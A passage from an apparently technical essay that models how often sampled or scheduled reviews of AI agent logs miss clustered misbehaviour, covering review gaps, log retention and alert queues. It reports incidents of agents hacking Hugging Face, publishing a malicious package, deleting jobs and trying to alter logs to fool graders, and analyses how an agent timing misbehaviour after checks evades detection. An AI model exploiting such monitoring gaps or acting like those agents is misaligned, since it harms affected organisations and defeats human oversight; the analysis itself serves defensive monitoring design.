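The formula also assumes that the team's choices are unrelated to where the events happen. Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring leaves out some agent use in ways that a sufficiently aware AI could in principle predict. It thinks Mythos Preview would be unlikely to exploit this, and that the gaps probably act more like a fixed cut in the detection rate. If each event had a one-in-five chance of falling outside the monitored traffic, a 25% sampling rate would in effect be 20%. The chance of catching at least one of ten events would drop only from 94% to 89%.

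### Picking hours or sessions

In time-window sampling, all the events in one window share the same luck. Suppose a team picks each of the 720 hours in a month with probability 5%. If 100 events fall in 100 different hours, the team misses them all with probability 0.95^100, or 0.6%. If all 100 fall in one clock hour, the team has to pick that hour, and it fails to do so 95% of the time. (Picking exactly 36 hours would lower the first figure to 0.4% and leave the second at 95%.)

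Sampling whole sessions works the same way, except that the chance of missing every event depends on how many sessions contain events. The table gives the chance of missing all 100 events when each is visible in only one entry.

| What the reviewer reads | Events in 100 hours and 100 sessions | Events in one hour but 100 sessions | Events in 100 hours but one session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of entries | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
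| 5% of hours | 0.6% | 95% | 0.6% |
| 5% of sessions | 0.6% | 0.6% | 95% |

In all nine cases the reviewer finds five events on average. Where the table shows 0.6%, they usually find between two and nine. Where it shows 95%, they find all 100 one time in 20 and otherwise none. A team that estimates the month's total by multiplying its findings by 20 will be right on average in every case, but in the 95% cases each monthly estimate will be either zero or 2,000.

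An hour-long burst rarely starts exactly on the hour, so it usually overlaps two clock hours. That lowers the chance of missing it, but only to about 90%.

Sampling single entries looks best in the table only because the reviewer there can recognise an event from one entry. In the dating-app case that Anthropic described, no single exchange revealed the deception. If a reviewer needs to see two events from the same cluster to recognise either, the chance of catching a cluster of 19 events at a 0.2% sampling rate falls from 3.7% to less than 0.1%. A reviewer who reads a whole hour or session will see the events together if the team picks the one that contains them.

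### Looking at single moments

Suppose a reviewer makes spot checks every T hours on average. An agent misbehaves visibly and continuously for L hours, starting at a time unrelated to the schedule. Three simple schedules give different chances of missing the misbehavior.

**Poisson times.** The number of checks during the burst follows a Poisson distribution with mean L/T, so the chance of none is e^(−L/T).

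If the reviewer checks at regular times, T hours apart, a burst lasting L hours is equally likely to start anywhere between two checks. The reviewer misses it if it starts in the first T − L hours after a check, because it then ends before the next one. The chance of missing it is 1 − L/T, or zero if L is at least T.

**One random time per interval.** The team divides time into intervals of T hours and checks once in each, at a random moment. If the burst lies within one interval, the chance of missing it is again 1 − L/T. If the burst spans two intervals, with a hours in the first and b hours in the second, the chance is (1 − a/T)(1 − b/T), which equals 1 − L/T + ab/T². Averaged over all starting times, the ab/T² term is (L/T)³/6, so for L up to T, the chance of missing the burst is 1 − L/T + (L/T)³/6.

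| Schedule | L is half of T | L equals T |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson times | 61% | 37% |
| One random time per interval | 52% | 17% |
| Regular times | 50% | 0% |

The average number of checks during a burst is L/T on all three schedules. When L equals T, regular checks hit every burst once. Poisson checks hit 37% of bursts once and 26% at least twice, and miss the other 37%. The extra checks on the same burst may be informative, but they don't help to catch it.

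If an agent sends 100 bad commands in an hour and each is visible for only one second, Poisson checks averaging one an hour have a 97% chance of missing them all. If the misbehaviour were visible for the whole hour, the chance would be 37%.

With Poisson checks, the chance of missing every event depends only on the total time during which at least one is visible. Suppose 100 events are visible for one minute each, and checks again average one an hour. If the events don't overlap, the chance of missing them all is e^(−100/60), or 19%, whether they run back to back or are scattered over the month. Clustering raises that chance only if the events overlap. If all 100 were visible during the same minute, it would be 98%. With regular hourly checks, clustering can lower the chance, because a reviewer can't miss a 100-minute run of events but has about a 19% chance of missing all 100 if they are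 scattered at random.

### A formula for any schedule

The same reasoning works for any schedule that keeps the same statistical pattern over time, even if the review gaps aren't independent.

The chance that a burst starts in a particular gap is proportional to the gap's length. In a gap of g hours, the reviewer misses the burst if it starts in the first g − L hours. If the gap is shorter than L, the burst can't fit inside it. The miss probability is therefore the average amount by which gaps exceed L, counting shorter gaps as zero, divided by the average gap length.

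Suppose the gaps between a reviewer's checks are 1, 1 and 10 hours, repeated forever, and a two-hour burst starts at a random time. The reviewer misses the burst if it starts and ends between two checks. This can happen only if it starts in the first eight hours of the 10-hour gap, so the probability of a miss is 8/12, or 67%. If the same number of checks were spaced four hours apart, the reviewer would miss a burst that started in the first two hours of any gap, and the probability would be 6/12, or 50%.

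To write this as an integral, count a gap once for each length u between L and g. Adding these up over all gaps gives the average excess, so

miss probability = (1/T) × ∫ P(gap > u) du, with u running from L to infinity

where T is the average gap. For exponential gaps, P(gap > u) is e^(−u/T) and the result is e^(−L/T), as before. When every gap is T, the result is 1 − L/T.

If a burst starts at a moment unrelated to the review schedule, no schedule with the same average gap is more likely to catch it than a regular one. A long gap adds to the total time by which gaps exceed the burst's length, and a very short gap can't reduce that total. This is why a few extremely long pauses, as in heavy-tailed reviewing, can cause so many bursts to be missed.

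### Why check at Poisson times?

Evenly spaced checks are the best way to catch such a burst, but checks at random (Poisson) times are harder to predict and give accurate long-run averages.

Wolff (1982) proved the claim about averages in *Poisson Arrivals See Time Averages*. If an agent spends 2% of its time misbehaving, the share of Poisson checks that find it misbehaving approaches 2% as the checks accumulate, whether the misbehaviour comes in one long stretch or in thousands of short ones.

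The proof divides time into tiny steps. The chance of a check in a step of length dt is λ dt, whatever has happened so far, where λ is the average number of checks per hour. The expected number of checks that find the agent misbehaving is therefore λ times the expected time it spends misbehaving. Wolff shows that the difference between the actual number of these checks and λ times the actual time spent misbehaving has no tendency to grow or shrink, and becomes negligible compared with the total time.

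The theorem requires that the agent's behaviour up to any moment be independent of later checks. This condition fails if the agent can read the reviewer's calendar. It also fails if the reviewer looks whenever an alarm goes off, because the checks then depend on what the agent has been doing.

Checks made at times that look Poisson can still give a biased sample. In Wolff's example, customers pass through two servers in a row, and each customer needs the same amount of time at both. Customers reach the second server at Poisson times, but the workload they find there differs from its average over time, at least when traffic is light. *On Arrivals That See Time Averages* (1990) gives a condition that doesn't require Poisson times, which is that the chance of a check at any moment must not depend on the state of the system.

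Wolff also extends the theorem to checks whose average rate changes. These checks give an average that is weighted towards the periods with more checks. Suppose a team checks three times as often during the eight working hours as during the other 16. A fault present throughout those 16 hours, two-thirds of the day, will turn up in only 40% of the checks. The team can correct for this if it knows the two rates.

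Checking at random times estimates the share of time a fault is present, which can differ from the share of requests it affects. Tariq, Dhamdhere and colleagues (2005), in *Poisson versus periodic path probing (or, does PASTA matter?)*, explain this for packets, the small units in which data crosses the internet. A router drops packets when its queue is full. The share of test packets sent at random (Poisson) times that it drops estimates the share of time the queue is full, but bursts of ordinary traffic can lose a larger share of their packets. Suppose a fault occurs for one hour a day, when 20% of requests arrive. About 4% of spot checks at random times will find it, but it will affect 20% of requests.

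### Being hard to predict

Unpredictability matters most if an agent can tell when someone has just checked. Suppose it misbehaves right after a check, for half the average gap between checks. Regular checks will never catch it. With one random check per interval, it goes undetected 88% of the time. With Poisson checks, it goes undetected 61% of the time, no matter when it starts.

An agent can't react this way if the team waits until the end of the month to pick which past moments to check in the stored logs. Checks at regular intervals could still keep landing on the same part of a repeating job. If the job goes wrong for the first 15 minutes of every hour, hourly checks have a 75% chance of never finding the problem. Poisson checks at the same average rate have a 0.2% chance of missing it for a whole day.

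Other irregular schedules also avoid this problem. In *The Role of PASTA in Network Measurement* (2006), Baccelli, Machiraju and colleagues simulated a queue and measured its delays at regular times, at Poisson times, and with gaps drawn from several other distributions, one of them heavy-tailed. Every schedule gave the right average as long as the measurements added no traffic. But regular measurements failed when the researchers made the traffic periodic and measured once every ten cycles, because each measurement fell at the same point in the cycle.

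The researchers also proved that when measuring doesn't affect the system, any "mixing" schedule gives the right average over time. A schedule is mixing, roughly, if its distant future is almost independent of its past. Poisson schedules are mixing, and so are many others.

Poisson estimates also varied more than those from regular or uniformly distributed gaps when delays at nearby moments were strongly correlated, because two Poisson measurements sometimes come so close together that the second adds little information. Baccelli and colleagues recommend random gaps with a minimum length, for example anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1 times the average. By the gap formula, this schedule misses 50% of bursts half as long as the average gap and 2.5% of bursts as long as the average gap, compared with 61% and 37% for Poisson times. Its weakness is that an agent that detects one check can predict that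 another won't come for a while.

When the measurements did add traffic, only Poisson times still gave the right average, but that average was for a system carrying the extra traffic. The researchers stress that working out what would have happened without it can be very hard. Reading a stored log doesn't change it, but a live check that an agent can detect may change what the agent does. Even a perfect Poisson schedule then measures only how the agent behaves while it is being checked.

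### What went wrong with Poisson models of the internet

Three years before recommending Poisson checks, Paxson had helped to show that most internet traffic isn't Poisson.

In that earlier work, *Wide Area Traffic*, Paxson and Floyd (1995) analysed 24 records of traffic between computer networks. The times when people started remote logins and file-transfer sessions fitted a Poisson process with a constant rate within each hour, but activity within the sessions did not. In remote logins, an exponential distribution with the same mean as the observed gaps between packets predicted that almost 70% of them would be longer than a second, but only about 15% were.

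File transfers were even more uneven. The largest 0.5% of bursts carried about half of the data, compared with about 3% if burst sizes followed an exponential distribution. With so much data in so few bursts, samples can differ widely. Four shorter records contained between 238 and 552 bursts each, so the largest 0.5% was only one to three bursts. Those few bursts carried about 60% of the data in two of the records and about 15% in the other two.

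These are records of early internet traffic, so they can't show how often AI agents fail, but their structure is a useful comparison. Thousands of unrelated users may well start their sessions at close to Poisson times, while the serious events cluster in a few of those sessions. A model that correctly predicts the number of sessions per hour could then be badly wrong about the number of events.

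Paxson and Floyd also warn that a long quiet period can be misleading when a network decides whether to accept more traffic based on how busy it has been recently. They compare this to people in California who began to think a large earthquake was unlikely because there hadn't been one for a long time.

An audit team can make the same mistake. Suppose a system produces 1,200 serious events a year, all in the same month. Samples from the other 11 months will correctly show no serious events. A 0.2% sample of entries has a 91% chance of catching at least one event in the bad month, but the team can't predict that month from the earlier results.

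Poisson measurements had trouble with bursts in practice too. In *Improving Accuracy in End-to-end Packet Loss Measurement*, Sommers, Barford and colleagues built a laboratory network with real routers and recorded every packet that entered and left the congested link. They then tested a standard tool that sends packets at Poisson times. Its packets often got through while the router was dropping others, so it wrongly reported no loss. It was also poorly suited to measuring the length of loss periods in short tests. A spot check on an agent can miss a problem in the same way if it falls between two bad commands.

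The researchers' own tool sent packets in a pattern designed to estimate how often periods of loss occurred and how long they lasted, and it was much more accurate with the same number of packets. *Loss Episode Metrics for IPPM* (Duffield, Morton and Sommers, 2012) proposed these two measures as an internet standard because the effect of lost packets depends on how they are grouped as well as on the average loss rate. A company could report the number and size of clusters in its AI logs along with its failure rate.

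The choice of schedule may make little difference to averages. In each of hundreds of sessions between computers around the world, Tariq and colleagues compared 600 test packets sent at random (Poisson) times with 600 sent at regular intervals. The median travel times differed by less than 1% in about 85% of sessions. Estimates of packet loss agreed less well, and when the researchers sorted sessions into six levels of loss, the two methods gave different levels for roughly 10% to 30% of them. The researchers attribute this partly to bursts and partly to having too few packets to measure low loss rates.

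They had no record of the true values, so both methods could have been wrong at the same time. They also suggest that regularly spaced packets may underestimate loss when bursts are much shorter than the gaps between packets. That seems to be a risk mainly when the bursts are synchronized with the packets. If a burst is one-tenth as long as the average gap, regular checks miss it 90% of the time and Poisson checks miss it 90.5% of the time.

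### Why a sparse sample looks Poisson

A team may also want to use its sample to judge whether events are clustered. If the sample is sparse, the events in it will look much less clustered than those in the log.

Suppose a log has m events per hour on average and an hourly Fano factor of F, and a team samples each event with probability p. The number it finds per hour has mean pm. Its variance is p(1 − p)m from the luck of the draw plus p²Fm from the changing number of events. Dividing by pm gives the formula already used for requests and failures:

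1 + p(F − 1)

As p gets smaller, the result approaches 1 whatever the value of F.

Suppose a month contains 10,000 serious events, with 100 in each of 100 hours and none in the other 620. The hourly Fano factor is about 86. A 0.2% sample contains about 20 events and has an expected Fano factor of 1.17. On average, about two pairs of sampled events share an hour, compared with 0.3 pairs if the 20 events came at random times. The sample therefore shows only weak signs of the extreme clustering, and in 17% of such samples no two events share an hour.

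The team could try to estimate the log's Fano factor, F, from the sample's, S, using F = 1 + (S − 1)/p, where p is the sampling rate. At a rate of 0.2%, this multiplies any error in S by 500. An error of 0.05, which is typical for 720 hourly counts even when the events are Poisson, becomes an error of 25 in F.

If a log is a Poisson process, randomly keeping each event with probability p produces another Poisson process with p times the original rate (Virtamo, *Queueing Theory / Poisson process*). A strongly clustered log can produce a sample that looks almost the same, so a sample that looks Poisson is poor evidence that the events in the log are independent.

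### What does a clean sample rule out?

Suppose a team reads 500 transcripts and finds no serious failures. If each transcript fails independently with probability q, the chance of finding none is (1 − q)^500. This is about 5% when q is 0.6%, so the team can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.6%. A shortcut called the rule of three puts this upper bound at about 3/n after n independent items without a failure, because e^(−3) is about 5%.

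Now suppose the 500 transcripts come from ten days picked at random from a longer period, with 50 from each day, and that the results of any two transcripts from the same day have a correlation of 0.1. If 1% of all transcripts fail, then when one transcript has failed, another from the same day has about an 11% chance of failing.

Each transcript scores 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and one score has variance v. If the scores were independent, the total for a day's 50 transcripts would have a variance of 50v. The correlation adds 0.1v for each transcript paired with each of the other 49, which raises the variance to 50v × (1 + 49 × 0.1), or 5.9 times as much. Survey statisticians call this multiplier the design effect. The 500 transcripts carry about as much information as 500/5.9, or 85, independent ones, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/85, or 3.5%.

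The two bounds apply to different periods. If the team picked its transcripts at random from everything logged on those ten days, it can still be 95% confident that the failure rate on those days was below 0.6%. The 3.5% bound covers the longer period, including the days when nobody read any transcripts. A company that wants to know whether its system is generally safe needs the 3.5% bound.

The 3.5% is also approximate, because the design effect compares variances, while the chance of finding no failures depends on how the failure rate varies from day to day. If failures happen only on bad days, when about 13% of transcripts fail, the exact bound is 3.4%. If days instead range continuously from good to bad, following a beta distribution (a common model for varying rates), the bound is 1.7%. In the most extreme case, every transcript fails on a bad day and none on a good one. Reading 50 transcripts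 from the same day is then no better than reading one, and ten days without a failure can't rule out a failure rate as high as 26%.

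## What is missed when the reviewer keeps an irregular schedule?

Suppose a plan calls for a check every four hours. The reviewer averages six checks a day, as planned, but often makes several within an hour and then none until the next day. A monthly count of checks would show nothing wrong, but the long pauses give events more time to start and end unseen.

### Why events tend to fall in long gaps

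Physics of Risk's *Waiting time paradox* illustrates the inspection paradox with gaps between events that last either 5 or 15 minutes, equally often. Someone who arrives at a random moment is three times as likely to land in a 15-minute gap as in a 5-minute one, because the longer gaps take up three-quarters of the time. The average wait for the next event is therefore 6.25 minutes, longer than the 5 minutes you would get by halving the average gap of 10 minutes.

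The same thing happens to a serious event that occurs at a random time and waits for a reviewer's next look. The chance that it falls in a particular gap is proportional to the gap's length g, and once there it waits g/2 on average. A gap twice as long therefore adds four times as much to the total delay. The mean delay is

E[g²]/(2E[g])

which University of Chicago's *STAT253/317 Winter 2019 Lecture 18* (2019) applies to passengers waiting for buses. If T is the average gap, this equals T(1 + CV²)/2, so the mean delay depends only on the average gap and the coefficient of variation. The table gives it for reviewers who all look once every four hours on average.

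| Gaps between looks | CV | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|
| Always 4 hours | 0 | 2 hours |
| Exponential (Poisson checks) | 1 | 4 hours |
| 1, 1 and 10 hours, repeated | 1.06 | 4.25 hours |
| As bursty as programmers' commits (B = 0.39) | 2.3 | 12 hours |
| As bursty as Wikipedia edits (B = 0.77) | 7.7 | 5 days |

Nobody has published a B for people who read AI logs, so the last two rows are only illustrations. They also include nights and holidays, which other people on a team can cover. But a reviewer could quite possibly average six looks a day and still leave the typical event unseen for days. The reader from earlier who goes through 20 transcripts every Friday afternoon averages one look every 8.4 hours, yet about 82 hours pass between an event and that person's next look.

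### Missing a burst when gaps have a heavy tail

The general gap formula gives the chance of missing a burst of misbehaviour that is visible for L hours. To apply it to heavy-tailed gaps, take the Lomax distribution, a power law that starts at zero instead of at some shortest gap. With a shape of 1.5 and a mean of T, the chance that a gap lasts longer than u is (1 + 2u/T)^(−3/2). Adding this up from L to infinity and dividing by T gives

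miss probability = (1 + 2L/T)^(−1/2)

| Length of the burst | Regular checks | Poisson checks | Lomax gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 T | 90% | 90% | 91% |
| 0.5 T | 50% | 61% | 71% |
| T | 0% | 37% | 58% |
| 3 T | 0% | 5% | 38% |
| 10 T | 0% | 0.005% | 22% |

The schedule hardly matters for very short bursts, because every reviewer misses nearly all of them. It matters a lot for long bursts, which a team would expect to catch. If checks average one an hour, a burst has to last three hours for Poisson checks to have a 95% chance of catching it, and more than eight days for checks with Lomax gaps to have the same chance.

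This reviewer's working pattern is ordinary. Half of the gaps are shorter than 0.3 T, and only about 1 in 100 is longer than 10 T, but those long gaps take up about a third of the total time.

A shape of 1.5 corresponds to a power-law exponent α of 2.5, and some human records are burstier than that. Karsai and Jo analysed the record of a Wikipedia editor with 1.1 million edits, for which α is 1.77. The mean gap is infinite at that value, so the calculation would need a maximum gap from the start.

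### An infinite average delay

A reviewer misses a burst of length L if they don't look for at least L hours after it starts. So (1 + 2d/T)^(−1/2) is also the chance that the next look comes more than d after an event. This delay exceeds 1.5 T for half of events and about 50 T for a tenth of them.

The mean delay under this model is infinite because it depends on the average squared gap, and when the shape is below 2, rare gaps are long enough to make that average infinite. If we count every delay longer than D as exactly D, the mean is T(√(1 + 2D/T) − 1), which grows without limit as D increases. It is 2T when D is 4T, 8T when D is 40T and 28T when D is 420T.

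In a real record, the average delay will tend to jump whenever the reviewer takes their longest break yet, so last quarter's average is a poor forecast.

Limiting the gap between checks to M hours fixes the problem. Suppose the reviewer behaves as before, but a colleague checks whenever M hours have passed without a check. The mean delay becomes (T/2)(√(1 + 2M/T) − 1), where T is the average gap without the colleague. The table uses a T of four hours.

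| Longest gap | Average gap | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|
| A day (24 hours) | 2.9 hours | 5.2 hours |
| A weekend (64 hours) | 3.3 hours | 9.5 hours |
| A week | 3.6 hours | 16 hours |
| 30 days | 3.8 hours | 36 hours |
| None | 4 hours | Infinite |

Lowering the limit from 30 days to a weekend takes about 15% more checks and cuts the mean delay by almost three-quarters. It also guarantees that the reviewer will see any burst lasting longer than 64 hours. A team could lower the limit even if it can't make its reviewers less bursty.

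### What stored logs change

A reviewer with stored logs can read on Monday what happened on Saturday, which live checks would have missed. The pause only delays discovery, as long as the records still exist and the reviewer goes back over the whole period.

The formula above also gives how long records need to last, if the retention period replaces the burst length. Suppose a reviewer looks once a day on average, reads everything in storage each time, and the company deletes logs after 30 days. With Poisson gaps, there is practically no chance that a record is deleted before anyone reads it. With Lomax gaps, the chance is 13%. If no gap can exceed 30 days, the chance is zero. A company therefore has to compare its retention period with the longest gap between reviews rather than the average gap.

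Some misuse takes even longer to detect because a reviewer has to see many requests together. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic is moving toward keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models, partly to connect requests that look harmless individually. If a campaign lasts 45 days, a reviewer with 30 days of logs can see at most two-thirds of it at once. If a company doesn't keep a customer's data at all, it can only monitor that customer's requests live.

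A case from Anthropic shows how much depends on the records. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes an eleven-month gap, ending in April 2026, in which classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons didn't run on some traffic. According to ai.rud.is, this traffic came from people giving feedback on the models, and the setting that turned off the classifiers also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged. But Anthropic had kept transcripts, so it could run a new classifier over them afterward. Excluding deliberate safety testing, the new classifier flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no evidence of worrying misuse in them.

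In the other case, an employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, and one of its sub-agents deleted a large number of jobs. People noticed because the jobs were gone. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to check this against.

An agent could also tamper with the logs. OpenAI found that the models involved in the Hugging Face attack sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs to fool automatic graders. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that graders and monitors read. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* reports that no agent in its collection took effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from logs, but an agent that erased its traces well would be less likely to appear in such a collection.

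### Can anyone still undo it?

A complete log doesn't help much if the harm is permanent by the time someone reads it. Replacing a stolen password helps if the thief hasn't used it yet, but a company can't recall data that someone has copied.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a case in which almost any human review would have come too late. Anthropic's Mythos 5 model published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python code. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model then used credentials taken from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

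If staff can reverse an action for D hours after it happens, the chance that the next check comes too late is the miss probability with D in place of L. When D is 12 hours and the reviewer checks every four hours on average, that chance is 5% with Poisson checks, 38% with Lomax gaps and zero with regular checks. According to OpenAI, the agents in the Hugging Face attack went from running code on one server to having administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

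Reviewing stored logs works for actions that stay reversible for longer than the longest gap between reviews. For other actions, something has to block the action or stop the agent before a person reviews the log.

### When agents work and reviewers don't

The formulas so far assume that events happen at times unrelated to the reviewer's pauses. That assumption often fails without anyone planning it, because people start long jobs before they go home and the agents run overnight or through the weekend.

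Suppose someone watches a system continuously, but only from 9:00 to 17:00 on weekdays. An event at a random moment of the week waits 15 hours on average to be seen. The weekend break, from Friday 17:00 to Monday 9:00, takes up 38% of the week but contributes 80% of the total waiting time. With the same timetable, the average wait rises to 32 hours if the events all happen at random moments during the weekend break, and falls to zero if they all happen in office hours.

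An average review rate doesn't show how much the chance of missing misbehaviour varies over the day. Suppose a team makes spot checks at random moments, averaging 23 during a 12-hour day shift and one during a 12-hour night shift. The overall average is one check an hour, but misbehaviour that is visible for one hour within a single shift has a 15% chance (e^(−23/12)) of being missed by day and a 92% chance (e^(−1/12)) by night.

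| Share of bursts that happen at night | Chance of missing a burst |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| Half | 53% |
| 90% | 84% |
| All | 92% |

If the team spread the same 24 checks evenly over day and night, the chance of missing a burst would be 37% in every row. Weighting the review rate by when bursts happen helps, but the estimated chance is still too low. If 90% of bursts happen at night, the weighted average is 0.27 checks an hour, which gives a miss probability of 77% instead of the correct 84%. Reporting each shift separately is safer.

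Long runs will almost always overlap with hours when the reviewer is away. Anthropic (2026) reports that the runs in its four incidents each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Even the shortest was longer than an eight-hour shift, and a 34-hour run that starts at 17:00 on Friday ends at 3:00 on Sunday.

The attack on Hugging Face also took place mostly at a weekend. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) lists about 17,600 recorded actions between Thursday 9 July and Monday 13 July, including 7,677 on Saturday and 3,892 on Sunday. The weekend accounted for 66% of the actions in about 45% of the time. Hugging Face says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it has improved its alerts so that a serious one pages a responder within minutes, "any day of the week".

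This is suggestive, but one attack can't show that weekends are riskier, and nothing indicates that the agents chose the weekend. Hugging Face also doesn't say that its staff were away. According to noze, several security systems produced signals during the attack, but nobody connected them because the alerts had too low a priority.

OpenAI's account of the same incident is a counterexample, because staff investigated all three alerts even though they came on a Saturday (27 June) and two Sundays (5 and 19 July). After the first alert, responders found agents using a software service as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation, and a better rota wouldn't have changed that judgment.

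OpenAI has since set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging concerning activity, with a page at any hour for the most severe alerts. If the people paged can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers, which would limit the harm done during an absence, but all of these measures depend on the monitor flagging the activity first.

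### How long discovery has taken

Companies have published enough dates to measure a few delays. The table combines dates from OpenAI, Hugging Face, Anthropic and ai.rud.is.

| What happened | Began | Discovered or stopped | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents broke into Hugging Face, as seen by Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | By 13 July | About 2 days |
| OpenAI's agents reached the internet before the attack | 8 July 2026 | Alert on 19 July, link to the attack on 20 July | 11 to 12 days |
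| Contractors used an improperly obtained key to reach Anthropic's models | April 2026 | About two weeks later | About 2 weeks |
| Earliest of Anthropic's three incidents reported in July | April 2026 | 24 July | About 3 months |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January 2026 | August | About 7 months |
| Classifiers didn't run on feedback traffic | May 2025 | April 2026 | About 11 months |

Irregular reviewers don't explain most of these delays. Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, and had found the first three incidents by the next day. The transcripts had been available for months, but Anthropic had lacked a reason to search them. In effect, the review gap for that question ran from April to July. The fourth incident took longer to find because the first search left out the transcripts that contained it.

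Outsiders did not speed up detection. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had noticed the intrusion before Anthropic notified them on Monday 27 July, three days after it identified the incidents.

OpenAI had earlier chances to respond. An internal team saw an agent using the message board around 26 May, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't realise how significant it was. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it tested this when it already knew the details of the incident.

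People could act quickly once they knew about a problem. Anthropic cut off the contractors within 90 minutes of learning about them, but the contractors had already had access for roughly two weeks. The table can only include problems that someone eventually found, so typical delays are probably longer than the ones it lists.

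## What happens when a cluster reaches the review queue?

Even if the monitors flag every event in a cluster, each flag waits in a queue until a reviewer reads it. The wait depends on the number of reviewers, how long each review takes, how unevenly the flags arrive and the order in which reviewers take them.

### Waits when alerts arrive at random

A reviewer who spends 30 minutes on each alert can clear two an hour. If 1.6 alerts arrive per hour on average, the reviewer's utilisation is 80%, which leaves them idle a fifth of the time. Alerts still wait, because some arrive close together by chance.

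The Erlang-C formula gives the probability P that a new alert finds every reviewer busy. It assumes that alerts follow a Poisson process and that review times follow an exponential distribution. For n reviewers who share one queue at utilisation u,

P = N/(N + S)

where N is (nu)^n/[n!(1 − u)] and S is the sum of (nu)^k/k! for k from 0 to n − 1. The average wait before a review starts is P/(nμ − λ), where λ is the number of alerts that arrive per hour and μ is the number one reviewer can clear per hour. The table gives this wait for 30-minute reviews.

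| Utilisation | One reviewer | Four reviewers sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 80% | 2 hours | 22 minutes |
| 90% | 4.5 hours | 59 minutes |
| 95% | 9.5 hours | 2.2 hours |

At 100% utilisation the queue has no stable length and waits keep growing.

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) applies the formula to people who approve AI agents' actions. SARC is a proposed framework for turning laws and company rules into automatic checks on agents. Some checks pause an action and escalate it to a person. Besanson compares the average wait with the action's reversibility window, which is how long someone can still undo the action without growing costs. If the wait is longer than the window, the company needs more reviewers or has to block such actions automatically. Besanson also suggests escalating earlier, but warns that stricter rules send more cases to the reviewers, which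 lengthens the queue. If nobody can respond within the window, SARC denies the action.

In one of Besanson's examples, an agent's purchase orders of €50,000 or more wait up to ten minutes for a procurement manager. If each decision took five minutes on average and four managers were busy 80% of the time, the average wait would be under four minutes. But the chance of waiting longer than t is P × e^(−(nμ − λ)t), where P is the chance that a request has to wait at all, n is the number of managers, μ is the rate at which each manager decides requests, and λ is the rate at which requests arrive. For ten minutes, that chance is about 12%. The real share would be slightly lower, because each request that times out shortens the queue for the others. So an average wait well under the limit doesn't guarantee that people will see nearly all the requests in time.

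Besanson states the Poisson assumption, but a cluster violates it. If 50 purchase orders arrived at once because several agents had made the same mistake, the four managers could decide about eight of them in ten minutes. SARC would deny the other 42, including any that were legitimate. Denial works only for actions that haven't happened yet, so an alert about a completed action has to wait in the queue.

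### Waits when alerts arrive in bursts

Kingman's approximation drops the Poisson assumption. In the form that Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) give in *Queue & AI*, the average wait for a single reviewer is roughly

s × [u/(1 − u)] × (a² + r²)/2

where s is the average review time, a is the CV of the gaps between arriving alerts and r is the CV of the review times. With 30-minute reviews, 80% utilisation and r = 1, the wait is 2 hours for Poisson arrivals, the same as in the table. If the CV of the arrivals is 3, it is 10 hours. The reviewer has just as much free time in both cases, but with bursty arrivals most of it comes when there is nothing to review.

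Making review times more uniform would hardly help, since lowering r from 1 to 0.5 would cut the wait only from 10 hours to 9.25. To get back to a two-hour wait, the team would have to lower the reviewer's utilisation to about 44%, which means sending 0.9 alerts an hour instead of 1.6.

The approximation is most accurate when utilisation is close to 100%, but it works well enough at 80% in at least one case. If many short gaps are drawn from one exponential distribution and a few long gaps from another, an exact calculation can give 9.6 hours for the same CV of 3.

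A bigger problem is that the formula assumes the gaps are independent. In much of the AI traffic described earlier, busy periods tended to last. A queue then has less time to clear between bursts, and waits can be far longer than an estimate based on the CV.

The formula also needs both variances to be finite. If the gaps between alerts have infinite variance, the formula gives an infinite average wait, but the true average can be finite because an extremely long gap only leaves the reviewer idle. If review times have infinite variance, the true average wait is infinite because other alerts have to wait for an extremely long review to finish.

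For a single large cluster, simple arithmetic is more useful than a long-run average. Suppose 50 alerts arrive at 9:00 on Monday for a reviewer who clears two an hour and works eight hours a day. If no more alerts arrive, the reviewer finishes at 10:00 on Thursday, and the average alert waits a little over 12 working hours.

If other alerts keep arriving at 1.6 an hour, the reviewer can reduce the backlog by only 0.4 alerts an hour, so clearing it takes about 125 working hours, or more than three weeks. At 50% utilisation it would take 50 hours. Spare capacity that may look wasteful in a quiet month determines how quickly a team recovers from a cluster.

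### Oldest first or most severe first?

If five of those 50 alerts are urgent and the reviewer takes all the alerts in order of arrival, the urgent ones wait 12 hours on average, like the rest. If the reviewer takes the most severe first, the urgent ones wait one hour on average. The one-hour average depends on whether the software or person ranking the alerts identifies all five as urgent.

The cost of a wrong ranking is greater when new alerts keep arriving, because they can keep overtaking the misjudged one. For a single reviewer with Poisson arrivals and exponential review times, an alert waits on average

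su/(1 − fu)²

where f is the share of alerts that rank above it. With 30-minute reviews and 80% utilisation, the most severe alerts wait 24 minutes on average and the least severe wait 10 hours. The average over all alerts is still 2 hours, because changing the order doesn't change the amount of work.

At 95% utilisation, the most severe alerts still wait less than half an hour, while the least severe wait 190 hours. A team that tracks only its urgent alerts could therefore not notice that it is overloaded. The long waits for the least severe alerts arise in the same way as those in the priority-list model of human activity.

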